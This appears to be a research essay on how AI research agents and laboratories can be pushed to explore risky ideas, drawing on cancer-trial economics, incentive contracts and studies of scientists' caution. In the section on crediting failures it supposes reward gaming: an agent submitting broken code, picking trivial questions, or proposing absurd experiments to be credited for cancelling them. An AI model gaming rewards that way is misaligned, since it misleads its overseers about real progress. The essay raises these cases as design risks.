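In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, teams of five agents tried to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safety training. Starting each agent with a different human idea made the team's proposals more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Most later proposals belonged to a single family, and these teams did no better than teams without human ideas. In a test on a different problem, removing the forum where agents shared results lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement, though the researchers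 ran each version only once.

Sharing may therefore help agents more than the loss of variety hurts them. But while the organisers of the gem game knew where every diamond was, nobody knows whether the families of methods that the agents abandoned contained a better method.

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, controlled how much ten copies of a small language model could see of one another's past choices. More information generally helped or did no harm in a game where one agent's trial of an unknown option informed everyone. The group did best with no such information in a game where agents could benefit from the others' contributions without contributing themselves. The first game more closely resembles research, but the extra information covered the others' choices and not their payoffs.

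Agents working alone can also get stuck. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming task. The runs levelled off at scores ranging from 68 to 100, and each mostly kept refining its early ideas. To counter this, the researchers periodically paused the agent and started four copies that had its files but not its conversation history. The copy with the best score carried on. Across 13 tasks, this gave an average score of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs with the same total compute.

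A laboratory that removes the incentive to free-ride may still have to break its agents' habits. Fork-and-flush only partly protects ideas that need long tests. Each copy gets about 6% of the total budget before the researchers compare scores, so an idea that starts slowly could still lose.

### Rival laboratories

Nobody directs all the competing AI companies, and discoveries leak from one to another. The calculation for the five players also applies to five laboratories, so each would rather use the known method and let a rival search for a better one.

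But laboratories also compete for customers, which gives them a reason to look for something different. If a laboratory that discovered the 10 could keep it secret and earn 20 from it in the second round, the average gain from a test would rise from 1 to 3, which is more than the loss of 2.

Secrecy can also waste effort, because rivals may repeat one another's failures. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) analyses a game in which players see what the others try but not how it turns out. They still experiment too little, because they ignore the value of their experiments to everyone else. However, a player may experiment more to look successful, so that others join in and it can learn from them. A laboratory that sees a rival devote many chips to a method may likewise conclude that the method works.

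The race to finish first may also mean that a laboratory leaves a crowded idea only for one that is quick to test.

Rivals may not search very widely even if they use different AI models and each wants to be different, because their ideas may still be too similar. Tang and Yang found that using a mix of language models closed only about a third of the gap in variety between the agents' ideas and human papers.

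## Whether patient funding produces more breakthroughs

Researchers may leave a question to others because they alone would bear the cost of answering it, or avoid it because the answer would take too long. Cancer research is the closest parallel to an AI idea that needs a long, large training run. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, and this takes more time when the patients are already expected to live longer.

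### Fewer trials for patients who live longer

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, describe two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One, backed by a company, tested a treatment for cancer that had spread. It took three years and followed patients for a median of 12.8 months. The other, paid for by the government's National Cancer Institute, tested a treatment for early-stage cancer. It took 18 years and followed patients for a median of 9.1 years.

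The same pattern appears across cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread, who have a five-year survival rate of about 10%. Just over 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, whose survival rate is about 70%. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Adjusting for the years of life lost at each stage barely changes the pattern.

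Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers get fewer trials because scientists have fewer good ideas for treating them. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators accept blood cell counts and similar measures as early evidence that a drug works. Among these cancers, longer survival did not go with fewer trials. This suggests that the wait for results discourages research, although blood cancers also differ from solid tumours in other ways. The history of cancer prevention drugs fits this explanation. American regulators had approved only six, and all of them relied on either early indicators or publicly funded trials.

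Budish and colleagues estimate that these delays cost American patients diagnosed in 2003 about 890,000 years of life, worth around $89 billion.

### Impatience and the real cost of waiting

Some of that loss would occur even if every company were perfectly patient, because a treatment that arrives in three years is worth more to everyone than the same treatment in 18 years. A distortion exists only if companies avoid slow projects more than society would want.

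The model that Budish and colleagues use compares two quantities. One is the number of years for which society can expect to benefit from an invention, with later years counting for less:

total life = pδᵗ / (1 − δ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the number of years until the product reaches the market, and δ is the share of its value that a year's benefit keeps for each year of delay. The other quantity is the number of years for which the company can expect to profit:

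monopoly life = p[(ηδ)ᵗ − (ηδ)ᵀ] / (1 − ηδ)

T is the length of the patent, which typically starts at invention, and η is below 1 if the company is more impatient than society.

Suppose δ is 0.95, an impatient company uses 0.90 instead, and patents last 20 years. The table shows how much an 18-year project is worth compared with a three-year project that has the same cost, chance of success and yearly benefit.

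| Who is choosing | Value of the slow project |
|---|---|
| Society | 46% of the fast one |
| An impatient company with an endless patent | 21% |
| A patient company with a 20-year patent | 8% |
| An impatient company with a 20-year patent | 5% |

Society's own discount of 54% is the real cost of waiting, and anything beyond that is distortion.

Budish and colleagues looked for this distortion in practice by comparing public and private trials. Both became rarer as survival times rose, but private trials declined significantly more steeply. This supports the idea that companies are too reluctant to wait, though the comparison can't separate the effect of impatience from that of patents. It might also exaggerate the problem, since public funders may deliberately choose trials that companies have left undone. The $89 billion figure covers the whole cost of delay, including the part that would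 remain if companies were patient.

A secret training method has no patent to expire. It may leak, but if leaks usually happen some time after the laboratory starts using the method, a long test doesn't shorten the laboratory's lead. Budish and colleagues show that starting the patent clock at market launch would remove the patent distortion for the same reason. The second row of the table is therefore the better guide for an AI laboratory, though the laboratory's delays last months instead of decades.

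### How to pay for exploration

Incentives inside an organisation can also make people impatient. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies an employer who wants a researcher to try something new but can observe only successes and failures.

The model has two periods. In each, the researcher can use the usual method, try a new one or do no work. Suppose the usual method succeeds half the time. The new one has an average chance of 40%, but if it works once, its chance of working again rises to 80%. An explorer tries the new method first, keeps it if it works and otherwise returns to the usual one. On average, exploring produces 0.40 successes in the first period and 0.62 in the second, for a total of 1.02, compared with 1 from using the usual method in both periods.

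Whether the researcher explores depends on the pay:

| Pay rule | Usual method | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every success | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 1 for every success, dismissal after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 1 for a success in the second period only | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Workers who can be dismissed earn more by using the usual method, even though exploring is better for the employer. Paying them only for the later result makes exploring clearly the better choice for them.

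Manso derives the cheapest contract that gets the researcher to explore. It pays nothing for an early success followed by a failure, because that sequence is more likely when the researcher uses the usual method (25% in the example) than when the researcher explores (8%). The contract pays for two successes in a row and for a failure followed by a success.

The contract may even pay researchers for failing early. If the usual method works 90% of the time and the new one 85%, a researcher who tries the new one is 1.5 times as likely to fail at first, so early failure is fairly good evidence of having explored. But a researcher who did nothing would fail even more often, so the contract must also reward later success.

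The employer has to commit to these terms in advance, because a series of short contracts can't have the same effect. The researcher also needs prompt feedback to know when to give up on the new method.

If neither method takes the researcher any effort, the conflict with the employer disappears and only the choice of plan matters. An AI agent that reliably pursued its laboratory's goals would be in this position, and the laboratory could just tell it to explore. An agent trained on quick rewards might behave more like the employee.

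### Testing the idea with lemonade

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these predictions with 379 people in a computer game. Each player ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price and recipe. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district. The best strategy was to sell at the school, but this paid off only if the player also changed the recipe and price.

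| How players earned money | Share ending at the school |
|---|---|
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last 10 rounds, with the game ending early if profits were low | 45% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| The same threat of an early end, with compensation | 65% |
| Half of profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |

The two figures for players under threat leave out those whose game ended early. Counting those players as not having found the school lowers the shares to about 37% without compensation and 48% with it.

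Tolerating failure worked better when players were also rewarded for late results. Players on a fixed wage lost nothing by exploring, but only 55% of them kept careful records, compared with 82% of those paid for their results in the last 10 rounds. They also spent less time on each decision. Average profits per round were 111 units of the game's currency for players paid for late results, 102 for those on a fixed wage and 96 for those paid for results throughout.

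Players may have read the pay rule as a hint about the best strategy. In another version, players saw two possible rules and rolled a die to decide which applied. Of those paid only for late results, 69% still ended at the school.

This is good evidence that the timing of rewards affects how people explore, at least in a short game. It is weaker evidence about slow feedback, because every round gave an immediate result and exploring took no longer than playing safe. *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang, 2025) describes a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The repeat was still under way in March 2026.

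### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from real science concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder that supports biologists for long periods, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. According to MIT News, grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, lasted three to five years, had more specific aims and stopped at once if the agency did not renew them.

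In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared the two systems. They tracked, through 2006, the work of 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because these scientists were already outstanding, Azoulay and colleagues mainly compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the Howard Hughes scientists, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

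Howard Hughes funding appeared to raise the number of papers scientists published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The scientists also published 35% more failures, meaning papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' ages. If patient funding encouraged scientists to take risks, one would expect more successes and more failures. The keywords on their papers also changed in ways that suggested new lines of research.

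But the Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses people it expects to make breakthroughs, and matching on past publications can't capture everything its judges know. For example, they may have heard about a scientist's promising unpublished result. That scientist would probably have done well on an NIH grant too.

The appointment also brings prestige, which attracts citations. Grant reports in *The Scientist* on a later study by Azoulay and others of more than 3,600 papers that 424 investigators had published shortly before their appointments. These papers were cited 12% more than expected, though the appointment can't have improved them. Prestige is unlikely to explain the whole 96% difference in top papers. If the number of papers with more than x citations falls in proportion to 1/x², 12% more citations would put only about 25% more papers above any given threshold.

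Even if the effect is real, this comparison can't show how much of it came from longer funding and how much from greater freedom. Howard Hughes scientists got both, so the freedom to drop a failing project may have mattered as much as the time to finish a slow one.

An AI laboratory could separate these explanations more easily by giving identical copies of an agent the same chips and questions, then randomly assigning some copies a review every week and others a review every three months. The copies reviewed every three months could not have been chosen for being better scientists, because all the copies would be the same.

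### Why chemists play safe

Most scientists have no such protection, and ordinary career rewards may favour caution. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, examined about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts that mention at least two chemicals. They treated each pair of chemicals in an abstract as a link, then checked whether earlier papers had made it.

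Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals repeated known ones. Another 12.4% connected familiar chemicals in new ways, and 1.8% involved a chemical that was new to the literature. These shares hardly changed, although the number of untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

Bolder papers attracted more citations on average, but bold projects are more likely to end without a paper. Foster and colleagues calculated how likely each kind of project would have to be to succeed, relative to a repeat project, to receive as many citations on average.

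| Boldest link in the paper | Average citations | Break-even chance of success, relative to repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 8.38 | 1 |
| New link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 0.76 |
| New chemical | 12.90 | 0.65 |

If 90% of repeat projects led to a paper, at least 69% of projects testing a new link would have to do so to match them in citations. Foster and colleagues think this unlikely and conclude that repeat projects probably earn more citations. They suspect that some scientists take the risk anyway in the hope of exceptional recognition, since winners of 137 scientific prizes took more risks than their peers.

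That conclusion depends on a guess about how often projects fail, because failed projects leave no papers to count. Citations are also a poor measure of what society gains. A new link might bring its discoverer only three extra citations but open up a field for thousands of others. In that case, caution would be sensible for the scientist even though it harmed science.

Caution may do more harm in a mature field than in a young one. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (Wu, Li and Evans, 2018) describes earlier work in which Evans and others modelled how biomedical scientists choose topics. Staying close to popular topics was an efficient way to explore a young field, but in a mature one it led people to test the same failed ideas repeatedly, partly because nobody had published the failures. An AI laboratory might likewise do well with safe, quick tests for a while and need a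 different approach later.

### A reserved share of compute

The simplest way for a laboratory to copy the Howard Hughes Medical Institute would be to reserve some chips for long experiments and forbid managers to reassign them to quick ones. This would help most with projects that must start well before researchers run out of ideas that take little compute to test.

Manso describes a similar arrangement at Bank of America, which paid for experiments in 25 of its branches from a central fund so that a failure would not hurt any division's budget. The bank told the team in charge to aim for a 30% failure rate, but only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader worried that the bank would not accept the team if too many experiments failed. An AI laboratory could likewise spend its reserve on larger versions of methods that everyone already trusts.

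Patient funding also lets bad ideas run for longer. Suppose a laboratory starts 100 long experiments that each need 1 unit of compute, and 20 would eventually succeed. After a quarter of the run, half of the good ideas and 90% of the bad ones look poor. If the laboratory stops everything that looks poor, it uses 38.5 units and gets 10 successes, or 3.85 units per success. If it runs everything to the end, it uses 100 units and gets 20 successes, or 5 units per success.

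The extra 10 successes require 61.5 units, or 6.15 each. An impatient laboratory with plenty of equally good ideas would do better to use those units on new ones. Patience is the better choice in this example only if the slow starters are worth at least 1.6 times as much as the other successes, or if the laboratory is short of new ideas.

A laboratory that charges its teams for compute could charge less per chip-hour for longer experiments instead of setting aside a fixed reserve. Budish and colleagues show that, under simplified assumptions, the best research subsidy rises with the length of the delay. A slow project has to be unusually valuable to come close to breaking even, so the projects that go ahead only because of a subsidy tend to be good ones. Less of the money also goes to projects that would have gone ahead anyway. But a discount makes sense only if the teams are more impatient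 than the laboratory. If a deadline makes slow results less useful to everyone, a discount would hide that loss of value.

### Credit for informative failures

A laboratory could also reward failures it learns from. In the training run that scored crashed code as zero, the agent ended up proposing mostly two simple ideas, so punishing every failure can narrow what an agent tries.

It is hard to decide which failures to reward. An agent rewarded for any failure could keep submitting broken code, which is the shirking that Manso's contract has to prevent. Rewarding surprise would be better but still easy to exploit, because the agent could choose trivial questions with a 50% chance of either answer.

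As a safeguard, the laboratory could record before each test what it will do if the test succeeds and if it fails. A failure would earn credit only if the two plans differed enough to matter and the laboratory then followed the plan for failure. For example, a failed $17,000 trial would count if it led the laboratory to cancel a $14 million experiment it had already approved. Someone other than the agent would have to approve the large experiments, or the agent could propose absurd ones just to earn credit for cancelling them.

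This would take effort to run, and a laboratory might get much of the benefit with less effort. Copies of an agent don't fear for their jobs, so a laboratory that doesn't use research results as training rewards may only need to record every failed test where other agents will find it. That would at least stop them from repeating failed tests, which biomedical scientists did.

### Better early indicators

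A good early indicator shortens the wait for results, which helps both patient and impatient laboratories. This remedy has the best direct support of those discussed here, because longer survival did not lead to fewer trials for blood cancers that had accepted indicators. Budish and colleagues also find signs that the extra research on these cancers improved patients' health. The equivalent for AI would be a measurement on small models that reliably predicts how well a method will work on large ones.

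A bad indicator can lead to more research without producing anything useful. Levels of the protein PSA rise with the extent of prostate cancer, but PSA doesn't cause the cancer to progress, so a drug could lower it without helping patients live longer. AI agents would probably find ways to improve an indicator without improving the outcome faster than drug companies do, because they can run thousands of tests against the same indicator.

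Early results can also draw people toward the same approaches. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 733 programmers competed to write software for comparing genetic sequences. Programmers who could see one another's intermediate results concentrated on the most successful approaches, while the rest tried a wider range. The first group did better, but the problem was relatively simple. On a harder problem, where an early lead is a weaker guide to the final result, concentrating on the early leaders could do harm.

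Since 1992, American drug regulators have been able to approve drugs for serious diseases based on a promising early indicator. As a partial safeguard, the company must then run a study to confirm the benefit, and regulators can withdraw the drug if it doesn't or if the study finds none. An AI laboratory could similarly adopt a method after a good small-scale result and schedule a larger test to confirm it.

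Checking the indicator takes more compute. Suppose it picks the better of two methods 80% of the time. A laboratory would need about 20 pairs of large runs to have an 80% chance of showing that this was better than guessing. At $17,000 per run, the 40 runs would cost $680,000. With near-frontier experiments, they would cost $560 million. A laboratory could therefore afford to validate its indicators at moderate scale, but would mostly have to rely on them untested at the largest scale.
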